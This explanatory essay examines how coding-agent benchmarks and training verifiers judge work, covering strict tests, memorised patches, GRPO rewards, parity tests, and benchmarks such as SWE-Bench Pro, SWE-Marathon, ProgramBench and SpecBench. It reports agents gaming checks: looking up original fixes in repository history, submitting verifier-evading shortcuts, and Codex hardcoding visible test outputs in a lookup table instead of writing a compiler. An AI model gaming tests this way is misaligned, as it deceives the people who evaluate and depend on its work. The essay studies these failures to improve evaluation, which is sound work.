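Aggarwal and Hu flagged more SWE-bench Pro tasks for strict tests and unstated demands than OpenAI flagged for all faults combined. OpenAI may have missed some, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that its filter let through. Aggarwal and Hu may also have flagged too many. Their models didn't have access to the project's code, which sometimes settles a detail that the task leaves open, and the researchers had no tasks from this benchmark that were known to be sound, so they couldn't measure false flags on it. Their standard is also stricter, because they flag a task if even one reasonable fix would fail. The exact share of tasks with these faults is uncertain, but it is clearly too large to ignore when comparing agents.

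### How strict tests reward memory

Agents do pass some of the broken tasks. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate amounts to 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the count of the review with AI agents, and 482 by the engineers' count. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second, even if it solved every sound one. Lenient tests can't explain all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks according to the first review and about 69 according to the engineers. In the other cases, the model must have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from the existing code, or already memorized it.

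A model may already be able to reproduce the reference answer from its training, because the projects are public and their code is common training material. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1. OpenAI also used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of original patches. Gemini produced details of one patch when given only the task's identifier.

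Remembering the original patches can raise a model's score considerably, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model writes a correct fix in each of 100 tasks, but the tests for each task require a name that the task doesn't mention. The model remembers the original patch in 10 tasks and has a 6.9% chance of choosing the required name in each of the other 90. It passes about 16 tasks, 10 of them from memory. An equally skilled model that remembers none of the patches passes about 7. With fair tests, both would pass all 100, so the difference between their scores doesn't reflect their skill at repairing software.

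Agents can also look up the original patch. In a typical setup, the container holds the project's full history, including the developer's later fix. When Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on 60 SWE-bench Pro attempts with the history and the network available, it obtained the original solution or its tests in 19 attempts and passed 39 of the 60. It passed 30 when they removed the history and blocked the network. These precautions don't affect what the model remembers from training.

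### What false rejections do in training

A common method of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with those of the other attempts. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, its advantage is

*z<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

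*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives this formula with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if the advantage is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the ledger task. Four are valid, but only one of them uses the reference's name, `move_funds`, so the verifier passes only that one. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The accepted attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65. The other seven each have an advantage of (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38.

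| Attempts | Advantage with a perfect verifier | Advantage with the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 valid, resembling the reference | +1.00 | +2.65 |
| 3 valid, different from the reference | +1.00 | −0.38 |
| 4 invalid | −1.00 | −0.38 |

Training therefore discourages three sound ledgers as much as four that might lose money. It strongly encourages everything in the accepted attempt, including the function name and any other habits that don't affect correctness.

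On average, training still favours valid work. The mean advantage is +0.38 for the four valid attempts and −0.38 for the invalid ones, a gap of 0.76, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe this weakening with the factor *J* = 1 − *m* − *w*, where *m* is the rate of false rejection and *w* the rate of false acceptance. In the example, *J* is 1 − 0.75 − 0 = 0.25. The gap shrinks to 38% of its full size, rather than 25%, because the advantage formula also divides by the standard deviation, which is smaller than with a perfect verifier.

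If no attempt uses the required name, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is also 0 and the model learns nothing from the four correct ledgers. Groups in which every attempt fails are common, whatever the cause. In the first 127 updates of one training run by Liu and colleagues, 35% of the attempts belonged to such groups, each with eight attempts. Their software retired a task after three of these groups in a row, so a strict verifier can make it discard good tasks, as the filter in Endless Terminals can.

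The harm from rejecting correct work depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. Results like this support the view in the title of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

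Researchers can also correct for random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes training with 20% false rejections and 10% false acceptances inserted at random. Two methods that adjust for the error rates brought the results close to those of training with correct rewards. But the methods treat every valid attempt as equally likely to be rejected. A strict test rejects the same kind of solution every time, so knowing its error rate isn't enough to correct the reward.

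In mathematics, false rejections that follow a pattern lower the trained model's score, though not by much in the one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report. Researchers examined 226,000 answers that a program had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct, usually in an unexpected language, format or notation. A model trained after they repaired these false rejections scored 54.46, compared with 51.82 without the repair. The problem may be worse in software, because the name that a strict test requires changes from task to task, so a model can't learn it once and reuse it as it can with the notation that a mathematics checker accepts. The only general habits that help are guessing what the original developer would have written and recalling the original code.

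Liu and colleagues found that many tests in the data used to train software agents reject correct patches. They had a language model write correct patches that differed from the developer's and score them with the same program that supplies the training reward. Based on these scores, the model classified the tests as too restrictive in 3,143 of 17,861 tasks (17.6%). In one task, a user reports that a program's help text omits an option. A patch that added the option to the printed text earned a reward of 0 because the test also required a function to return the text.

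A small model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified when Liu and colleagues trained it on 7,500 tasks that had passed their review than when they trained it on 7,500 tasks, most of which had failed. This was true at all five points of comparison. However, more tasks had failed the review for lenient tests than for strict ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from tests rejecting correct work.

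### Stating the details in the task

The usual fix is to tell the agent everything the tests require. In SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues followed each task's problem description with a list of requirements written by people who could consult the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message, for example, a requirement gives that message. Where the tests use new functions or classes, the task also states their names and the form of their inputs and outputs. The pylint task would need only a short note of this kind about `get_annotation`.

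Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 8.2%, respectively. They attribute the lower scores to false rejections. That is probably part of the explanation, but the requirements also specify which files to change and which special cases to handle, which makes the work itself easier. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

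Adding requirements makes a task longer and less open. One task in SWE-bench Pro is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, a public catalogue of books. The description already explains the purpose and defines success, but eight requirements follow. They specify a function and the file that must contain it, the form of a web address, ten fields that each record must include, and what to do if Google returns more than one match. If each requirement settles one decision that had three acceptable options, together they divide the number of correct solutions by 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561.

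Deng and colleagues acknowledge that agents in this setting only have to carry out a specified repair, without resolving ambiguity. But resolving ambiguity is much of the work in a long task, since few customers would supply the eight requirements along with their request. The list is also laborious to write and easy to leave incomplete, because its author must notice every arbitrary choice the tests depend on. The audits of SWE-bench Pro suggest that Deng and colleagues missed many of these choices, and the team says that correct solutions may still fail the tests.

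Liu and colleagues add a missing detail to a task's issue only if it concerns behaviour that users can see. In a task from cookiecutter, a program that creates project folders from templates, the issue says that existing files should survive when one particular step fails. The tests also require them to survive when a different step fails. This requirement is reasonable, so the researchers' language model added it to the issue, as it did with missing requirements in 1,232 other tasks. When a test depends on the developer's internal design, the researchers discard the task, because describing that design in the issue would change the task from repairing the program to copying the developer's solution.

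Loosening the tests keeps the task open to different solutions, but it can let wrong work through. One test that Claude loosened for Aggarwal and Hu accepted any absolute file path that named pylint, including paths that the issue gave no reason to accept. Adding tests to catch wrong work can also cause correct work to be rejected. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. The project's researchers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and they had to revise or remove those tests.

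Authors can avoid some of this conflict by testing a program only through names the task has to specify anyway. The ledger's instruction lists four network requests because clients need them. A test that uses only those requests works whether the agent names its function `transfer` or `move_funds`.

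## Comparing the behaviour of two programs

A test that uses only the four network requests in the ledger's instruction is a behavioural check, which runs the agent's result and judges what it does, ignoring the code behind it. Whoever writes the check has to know the right reply to every request, and working these out by hand is slow. Sometimes an existing program can supply them. If the company wants a faster ledger that behaves the same as its current one, the verifier can use a behavioural check called a parity test, which sends each request to both ledgers and compares the replies.

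Parity tests are easy to produce in large numbers, because the old program generates the expected output for each new input. One SWE-Marathon task has 68,186 of them. But a parity test treats everything the old program does as correct, including details that the specification leaves open.

### Running the old and new programs side by side

Suppose the old ledger is a Ruby program and the agent has rewritten it in Rust, a faster language. A verifier could test the new version like this:

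1. Start both ledgers in separate containers with the same empty database, clock and time zone, so that their surroundings can't cause differences.
2. Send both the same request, for example to open an account with 5,000 cents.
3. Record everything a client could observe, here the status code and the text of the reply. For a program that runs in a terminal, this would be the printed text, the exit code (a number that signals success or failure) and any files it wrote.
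4. Remove or rewrite details that may differ between correct programs, such as the time of the reply.
5. Compare what remains.
6. Send the next request to the same two running ledgers, and continue until the list of requests ends.

A ledger service keeps its state between requests. A transfer may return the right reply and still record the wrong amount, and the error appears only when a later request reads the balance. Sending a long sequence of requests to one running service can therefore reveal faults that would not appear if each request went to a freshly started service.

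One task by Desai and colleagues follows this pattern closely. The agent rewrites a 4,000-line Ruby blog in Rust, and the two versions run on neighbouring network ports. The verifier compares them in 22 checks, then replays 2,000 requests, and finally simulates 30 clients at once.

The original program doesn't have to run during scoring. For ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, Yang and colleagues had an agent run the original beforehand and write its outputs into the tests. They also ran the original several times against each test and discarded any test it didn't always pass. Otherwise, a program that prints a random number would fail a test based on its own earlier output.

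### Equal bytes, close numbers or equal content

The strictest comparison is byte for byte, where every character must match, including spaces and line breaks. It needs no judgement from the verifier's author, but it can fail a result over a difference no user would notice. For example, if one ledger puts a space after each colon in its replies and the other doesn't, the bytes differ even though client programs read the same balance from both.

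Calculations with fractions need a different rule. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of operations can change the last digits. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A verifier can allow for this with a numerical tolerance ε and treat two numbers *a* and *b* as equal if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ ε.

The spreadsheet task in SWE-Marathon uses a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup>. The right tolerance depends on the size of the numbers. If the correct answer is 0.0000002, a program that always returns 0 would pass. A relative tolerance, |*a* − *b*| ≤ ε|*b*|, where *b* is the correct answer, avoids this problem but becomes too strict when *b* is zero. A tolerance is also wrong when the task requires exact answers. The ledger counts whole cents, so a tolerance of one cent would accept a service that loses a cent in every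 transfer.

A third method is to normalise both outputs before comparing them, by converting them to a standard form that leaves out irrelevant differences. The verifier might parse each reply and sort its fields by name, so that spacing and field order no longer count. If each ledger generates random account numbers, the verifier can replace the first account number in each output with "account 1", the next with "account 2", and so on. In the blog task, the verifier removes fields that change with every request, then compares the structure of the web pages and the shape of the data replies.

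Every normalisation also hides some differences between the programs' outputs. If the verifier sorts the list of past transfers before comparing, it accepts any order, which is a mistake if the instruction asked for the newest first. If it compares only the shape of a reply, it misses a wrong value in a field of the right type. A verifier's author has to know the specification well to decide which differences to ignore, so a parity test is less automatic than it looks.

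### How SWE-Marathon checks its tasks

The 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon, published in June 2026, show how much the choice of comparison depends on the task. The table describes six of them.

| What the agent builds | What the verifier uses as its standard | What the result must match |
|---|---|---|
| A Rust version of a Java program that draws network diagrams | The Java program, in about 560 tests | Every byte of three kinds of output file |
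| A C compiler | gcc, in 896 tests | The behaviour of the compiled programs |
| A language server for Java | An established server, Eclipse JDT-LS, in 68,186 tests | Its replies, after normalising file addresses and positions |
| A Rust version of a Ruby blog | The Ruby blog, in 22 checks | The structure of pages and replies |
| A spreadsheet like Excel | 18 tests | Correct results, with numbers within 10<sup>−6</sup>, and a usable interface |
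| A chat service like Slack | 143 tests of requests and crash recovery | The required behaviour, and a usable interface |

In the compiler task, two good compilers will translate the same C program into different machine code, so comparing the machine code would fail nearly every correct submission. The verifier instead checks that the translated programs behave the same.

A language server gives a code editor information about a program, such as where a function is defined. The protocol fixes the format of the messages but leaves much of their content open, including the wording of the explanation that appears when a programmer points at a name. A different Java server could therefore work well for programmers and still fail many of the 68,186 comparisons. The task is fair only because its instruction names JDT-LS as the program to match.

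The size of this suite also makes small faults in the tests more serious, because an attempt passes only if every scored reply matches. If one test in 10,000 depended on an arbitrary detail that the agent couldn't discover, the suite would have about seven such tests, and any of them could fail an otherwise perfect server.

For products like the chat service, an exact copy of the original's screens is neither required nor useful, since many layouts would work. In the interface review, an agent therefore tries ordinary tasks such as signing up and sending a message, and a separate judge scores what the agent records. The review can lower a submission's score but not raise it. Four products use the review, but it is optional for the file storage service. Desai and colleagues show that the tests alone aren't enough. One chat service passed all its tests of requests and protocols, but a registration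 window covered the screen and nobody could get past it.

Most attempts failed. The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify 526 of the failures, from ten of the tasks. The agent submitted software that didn't work in 41.6% of these failures and ran out of time in 31.4%.

Nearly all the failures also involved weak testing by the agent itself. In one attempt, an agent extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers, ran its own tests and got 34,212 passes and no failures. But its testing program silently accepted malformed input that the interpreter should have refused. The official verifier tested for those refusals, and the attempt failed. A parity test also needs invalid inputs, because two programs can agree on every sensible request and still differ on requests they should reject.

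### When the old program is also a shortcut

A submission can pass a parity test by secretly forwarding each request to the old program and returning its answer. Because the old program defines the expected output, comparing outputs cannot expose this. The verifier has to rule it out separately, by making the old program inaccessible during scoring or by examining the submission itself.

SWE-Marathon uses both methods, together with other protections against cheating. Desai and colleagues used a language model to audit the logs and submissions of all 1,300 attempts. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, and in 10.2% it submitted a result built to get past the verifier without doing the work. The rate of such submissions ranged from 0% to 26% across models. None of the 132 submissions the audit identified earned a reward.

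That result is encouraging, but it covers only the shortcuts that the audit could detect. The researchers treat their rates as lower bounds because some shortcuts leave no trace in the log. For instance, an agent might fit its program to the visible tests, and its attempt would count as an honest pass. The benchmark SpecBench tries to measure this kind of fitting with hidden tests.

Yang and colleagues met the same problem when they let agents use the internet. They told the agents not to look up the original source code and had nine language-model judges read each log. For the three stronger of the four models they tried, a majority of the judges found a violation in 20% to 36% of the tasks. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, often about whether reading the code of a third-party library counted as cheating. The researchers therefore cut off internet access. They also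 made the original program impossible to read and deleted any copies of it from the submission before testing.

### Rebuilding a program from the outside

ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues at Meta published in May 2026, takes parity testing further than most SWE-Marathon tasks do. Its 200 programs range from small terminal tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The agent has six hours and at most 1,000 steps, and it must run the original program to discover whatever the documentation leaves out.

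An agent with access to the source code wrote the tests. It measured which lines of the original program ran during testing and kept adding inputs to reach the others. It wrote 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests.

However, a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does. A test that only checks whether the program exited without an error may run thousands of lines and accept almost any output. To find such tests, the researchers ran the tests on a trivial dummy program. The dummy passed 18.5% of them on average when the test-writing agent received no feedback about weak checks, and 3.7% when an automatic filter pointed out the weak checks. The researchers then removed the tests that the dummy still passed.

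No model fully rebuilt any program, but Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The models still had a good deal of partial success, with Opus 4.7 passing about half the tests for an average program. Later that month, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported that GPT-5.5 had fully solved a first task. It did so at two reasoning effort settings, once in C and once in Python. Comparing the code of the two solutions would have shown almost nothing in common, but both behaved like the original program in every test.

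The share of tests passed is a poor measure of how much of a program works, as Yang and colleagues warn. Suppose 60 of 100 tests check variations of the same help message, and 40 check the calculations that people use the program for. A rebuild that prints the help correctly but calculates nothing would score 60%, higher than the 40% for a rebuild that does every calculation correctly but words its help differently.

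Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* tries to correct this and other defects that Vetto says it found in an audit of the original dataset. It is a new set of 50 tasks built in the same way, with extra controls for duplicated tests, faulty environments, opportunities to cheat and unfair demands. Five leading models write tests for each program, in up to 15 separate runs in total. Later steps remove duplicates, so a behaviour doesn't earn more credit just because several models thought of it. Some agents look for faults in each task, others repair them, and people make the final decisions. These are Vetto's claims about its own product, but duplicated tests can in principle distort partial scores. They don't affect whether a program passes every test.

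Results depend heavily on which programs the benchmark includes and how much the agent can learn about them. In April 2026, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the first results of a similar benchmark, which METR funded and developed with the research institute Epoch AI. By June, the benchmark had 25 programs (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, as in ProgramBench, but Epoch AI also supplies example test inputs and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt.

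The rebuilt program must reproduce the original's output exactly. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. The same model fully rebuilt none of the 200 programs in ProgramBench. The example inputs probably account for part of the difference, because they show the agent which behaviours count. The choice of programs may matter too. Yang and colleagues note that MirrorCode's creators picked the early programs by hand and preferred those whose documentation was nearly a full specification.

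Opus 4.7's most striking success was rebuilding gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The models may have seen the original code in training, as with SWE-bench, but they also rebuilt some programs for which a screening test found no sign of memorisation.

### When the old program is the specification

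A parity test compares the behaviour of the agent's program with that of a reference program, rather than comparing their text, so the agent's choice of names and programming language no longer matters. But the reference is still a single known answer, so the test may reject a correct program if correct programs can behave differently.

We can state the condition exactly. Let *P*(*x*) be the old program's output on an input *x*, *Q*(*x*) the new program's output, and *n* the normalisation. The new program passes if

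*n*(*Q*(*x*)) = *n*(*P*(*x*))

for every input the verifier tries. The specification, however, permits a set of outputs *V*(*x*) for each input, and the new program is valid if *Q*(*x*) belongs to *V*(*x*) for every permitted input. The two conditions agree on a tested input if *V*(*x*) contains exactly those outputs that normalise to the same form as *P*(*x*). If *V*(*x*) is larger, the test can reject correct work. If it is smaller, the test can accept incorrect work, because the normalisation hides an error or because the old program itself is wrong.

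In a migration, *V*(*x*) often contains little beyond the old program's output. Suppose an accounting department has used the old ledger for ten years, and its software only works if the ledger lists the newest transfer first. No document mentions this order, but a new ledger that reversed it would break the department's reports. The old program is the best available record of what its users rely on, so a strict comparison with it is reasonable.

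The company may not want the new version to copy everything the old ledger does. If the old ledger rounds a fee incorrectly, a parity test fails a new version that rounds it correctly. Sometimes that is the right result, because other systems have adapted to the wrong figure, but sometimes the test preserves a mistake that everyone wants fixed. The old program's output isn't enough to determine whether the error should be kept.

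Yang and colleagues settle such questions by treating the original program as the complete specification, so a test may check any output that it produces consistently. They argue that people can't agree on which details are meaningful, since even the eighth decimal place is vital in some applications. They also argue that the agent can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command. This rule makes the task consistent but doesn't quite guarantee fairness. A program could behave normally on every input except one secret word, and an agent with unlimited access to the program would still have almost no chance of finding that word.

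The researchers checked all 200 ProgramBench tasks for arbitrary demands. They found no test that used a command missing from the documentation, and only five programs whose output plausibly depended on details such as rounding. None of the tests for those five programs depended on such a detail. Arbitrary demands therefore seem rare in ProgramBench, at least by its creators' own count.

The original ledger task is different because it has no predecessor. In the earlier example, six open decisions about the replies gave it 729 correct behaviours. If the verifier's author builds a reference ledger and demands identical replies, the verifier accepts only one of them. Sorting the list of transfers before the comparison raises this to three, and also ignoring the error format raises it to nine. The author has to notice all six decisions before the verifier can accept every correct ledger.

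ProgramBench's filter flags any test that accepts either of two outputs, such as a command that begins with the name of either C compiler, "gcc" or "clang". The original program prints only one of them, so a test that accepts both is too lenient. If a task allows either compiler, however, the test should accept both.

### Results in no particular order

Databases provide a common example of behaviour that a specification leaves open. A user can write a query in SQL, the standard database language, for all customers in Paris without specifying an order. The database may then return the rows in any order. Two correct databases can return them in different orders, and the same database may change its order after an update.

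A verifier can sort both lists before comparing them, but it must keep duplicates. If the old program returns Ana, Ben and Ben, and the new one returns Ana and Ben, comparing only the distinct names would miss the lost row.

Partial orders need more care. If a query asks for transfers sorted by date, two transfers on the same day may appear in either order, but a transfer from Tuesday must not come before one from Monday. Sorting both lists before comparing them would hide dates in the wrong order, while comparing them line by line would reject a correct list that orders same-day transfers differently. The verifier should first check that the dates are in order, then compare the transfers within each day as an unordered group.

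### Programs without a defined meaning

C programs are harder to compare because the language doesn't define correct behaviour for some of them. A common example is a signed whole number that grows too large for its storage. On most computers, the largest value of C's basic integer type is 2,147,483,647. If *x* has this value, the C standard places no requirement on what a program does when it computes *x* + 1.

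Suppose a test program then checks whether *x* + 1 is greater than *x*. One compiler may produce code that wraps around to the lowest negative number, making the comparison false. Another may assume that numbers never overflow and replace the comparison with true. Both follow the standard. If the verifier treated gcc's result as the only correct one, it would reject a correct compiler that produced the other. Normalising can't help, since the standard permits any behaviour, including a crash.

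The remedy is to choose inputs that have only one correct result. Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, tests compilers by generating random C programs, compiling each one with different compilers, and comparing what the compiled versions do. It avoids programs whose behaviour the language leaves undefined, for instance by adding checks that prevent division by zero and signed overflow. It also avoids programs whose result depends on a choice that the C standard lets a compiler make differently each time, such as which of two function calls in a sum runs first. As long as the compilers agree on basic matters such as the size of an integer, each program has only one correct result, so if two compilers disagree, at least one of them has a bug.

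Using only inputs with a single correct result makes a parity test fair, but some tasks have too few such inputs. For example, a route planner may find several equally short routes between two towns, and sorting or rounding the output won't make them match. The old planner can still supply the shortest distance, but the verifier must separately check that the new route uses real roads, connects the towns and has that length.

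## What a passed test suite leaves unchecked

Even a fair test shows only what a program does with one sequence of inputs. The ledger's clients can send any requests in any order, before or after a crash, and a verifier has time to try only a small sample of these sequences, so a ledger that passes may still lose money on the next request. Tests easily miss faults in how two features interact, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features.

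### Features that work alone and fail together

Suppose the verifier sends the ledger the same transfer twice and confirms that the money moved only once. In a separate test, it sends a transfer, waits for the reply, restarts the service and checks the balances. A ledger that saves its balances to disk but keeps its list of used identifiers in memory passes both tests.

If the service crashes just after moving the money but before the client gets a reply, the client sends the request again once the service is back. The list of identifiers was lost in the crash, so the ledger moves the money a second time. Crashes are one of the main reasons a client would repeat a request, so this fault matters even though each feature works on its own.

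A program with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features and 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets, including the empty one. With 20 features, that is 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets, while a verifier with one test per feature would have 20 tests.

Twenty features don't require a million tests, though, because one test that uses five features covers ten pairs, and many features have no effect on each other. But the verifier's author can't know in advance which pairs interact, because that depends on how the agent wrote the program. For example, if a ledger records each identifier and the new balances in one database transaction, a crash can't leave one recorded without the other, so this fault can't occur.

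Small fault rates also add up. The table shows the effect if every feature works on its own and each pair of features has an independent 1% chance of failing when used together.

| Features | Pairs | Subsets | Chance that no pair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 90% |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 64% |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | 15% |
| 40 | 780 | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.04% |

The builder is equally careful in every row, but the largest program almost certainly contains a fault that tests of single features would miss.

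### Testing features separately and together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) uses held-out tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, to measure how well a program's features work together. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference answer of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Each task has visible tests of single features and held-out tests that combine them. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can match rows from two tables, collect rows into groups and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all three in one query. According to Zhao and colleagues, the held-out tests add no requirements, because the task description already calls for these combinations. The reference answer passes both sets of tests.

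The researchers subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one:

Δ = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>held-out</sub>.

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 38 percentage points.

In about 2,000 runs, agents repeatedly revised their programs, guided by the visible tests. Nearly all the models ended close to a perfect visible score, but their held-out scores varied much more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores, depending on the method for choosing which version of the program to develop further.

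The gap tends to widen with program size. The abstract of *SpecBench* says it grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code. The body gives 27 points and specifies that this is the growth in the 90th percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed. The figure therefore describes bad cases rather than typical ones. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

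The long tasks include compilers, databases and the operating system kernel, which may be harder to build than a short program for reasons other than length. Some of the test sets are also small. One database task has only 11 held-out tests, so a single failure changes the gap by about nine percentage points.

The most striking gap between visible and held-out test results came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through gcc and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its submission looked up each input program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

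Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The software that managed the run selected the lookup table instead because it compared versions by their visible scores.

### Reward hacking or inability

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. The lookup table is clearly an example, but they report that such deliberate exploits are rare. A more common failure was a database that handled each kind of query in separate code, with no shared record of tables and columns. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say the agent wasn't deliberately cheating.

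They also find that weaker models have larger gaps, as one would expect if the models simply couldn't do the work. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of all required behaviours right on its first try and a weak model gets 50%. Both then fix every fault that the visible tests reveal. If these fixes don't help with anything else, both models score 100% on the visible tests, but their held-out scores stay at 90% and 50%. The strong model then has a gap of 10 points and the weak model a gap of 50, although neither tried to cheat.

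One of SpecBench's case studies suggests that part of the gap comes from the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

Nearly all of this gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The held-out set has 61 tests of this kind. The compiler's developers had used a collection of over 900 valid C programs, which doesn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but a simpler explanation is that the developers didn't notice the omission. The autonomous agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, so the difference between the two sets of tests probably explains only part of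 their gap.

In another experiment, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in a database task, so the agents could evidently combine the features once they could see which tests failed. The gap barely changed in several other tasks, and the researchers suspect that those combinations were too difficult for the agents.

In the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger set of tests made conflicting demands on closely connected code. That can't be the full explanation, because failing the added tests would lower an agent's visible score, which by itself narrows the gap.

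An earlier study, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, provides better evidence that pursuing a visible score itself does some harm. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of the small program alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model with it. The success rate by the visible score was 26.4 points higher than by the hidden score after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps.

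The models were no less able at step 100 than at step 10, so inability alone can't explain the increase. But speeding up one small part of a process may barely change its overall speed, so the lack of an overall gain doesn't prove that the agent used a trick. *AgentSWE* (2026) also reports mixed causes in a benchmark where coding agents build other agents. Some builders fitted their work to the visible cases, and others delivered programs that looked complete but didn't work.

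The gap is therefore a useful measure of how much a visible score overstates a program's quality, but a poor measure of cheating. A small gap doesn't mean the program is good, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

Large programs sometimes pass held-out tests. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how the software company Cursor had groups of agents rebuild the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and didn't know about the final test suite, which contains millions of database queries with known answers. All four configurations of Cursor's new system reached 100% on it. Cursor was reporting on its own product, and the models may have seen SQLite's public code in training. Still, the result suggests that agents can make many features work together without seeing the tests, at least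 when they have a thorough specification.

### When agents extend their own programs

If fitting to visible tests caused most of these failures, agents that see no tests should largely avoid them. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, because its agents saw only written descriptions with a few examples. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend its earlier program without any record of its previous conversation.

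In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text and simple patterns. Later checkpoints add other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that builds Python into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it later, whereas keeping the search separate from the language makes other languages easier to add. Both designs can pass the first checkpoint, whose tests don't cover the later requirements.

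The researchers use three standards of success. The loosest requires a program to pass the core tests, which cover behaviour that the description states or shows. The next adds the current checkpoint's tests of error handling and less obvious cases. The strictest adds all tests from earlier checkpoints, to detect whether the agent has broken something that used to work.

GPT 5.5 had the best strict result of the 15 models. It passed the core tests at 131 of the 196 checkpoints (66.8%), all the new tests at 55 (28.1%), and the new and old tests together at 29 (14.8%). No model solved any problem from beginning to end.

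Part of this decline is unavoidable, because passing more tests is harder than passing fewer, and an early mistake can also fail every later checkpoint under the strictest standard. But the agents had no visible tests to exploit, and they still implemented the behaviour in the description far more often than everything it implied. This makes inability a more plausible explanation for much of the gap in SpecBench.

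Orlanski and colleagues also measured changes in the code that tests don't detect. One measure, erosion, shows how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. For each function *f*, they calculate

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where SLOC is the number of lines of code and CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the others have 20 each, so erosion is 160/360, or 44%.

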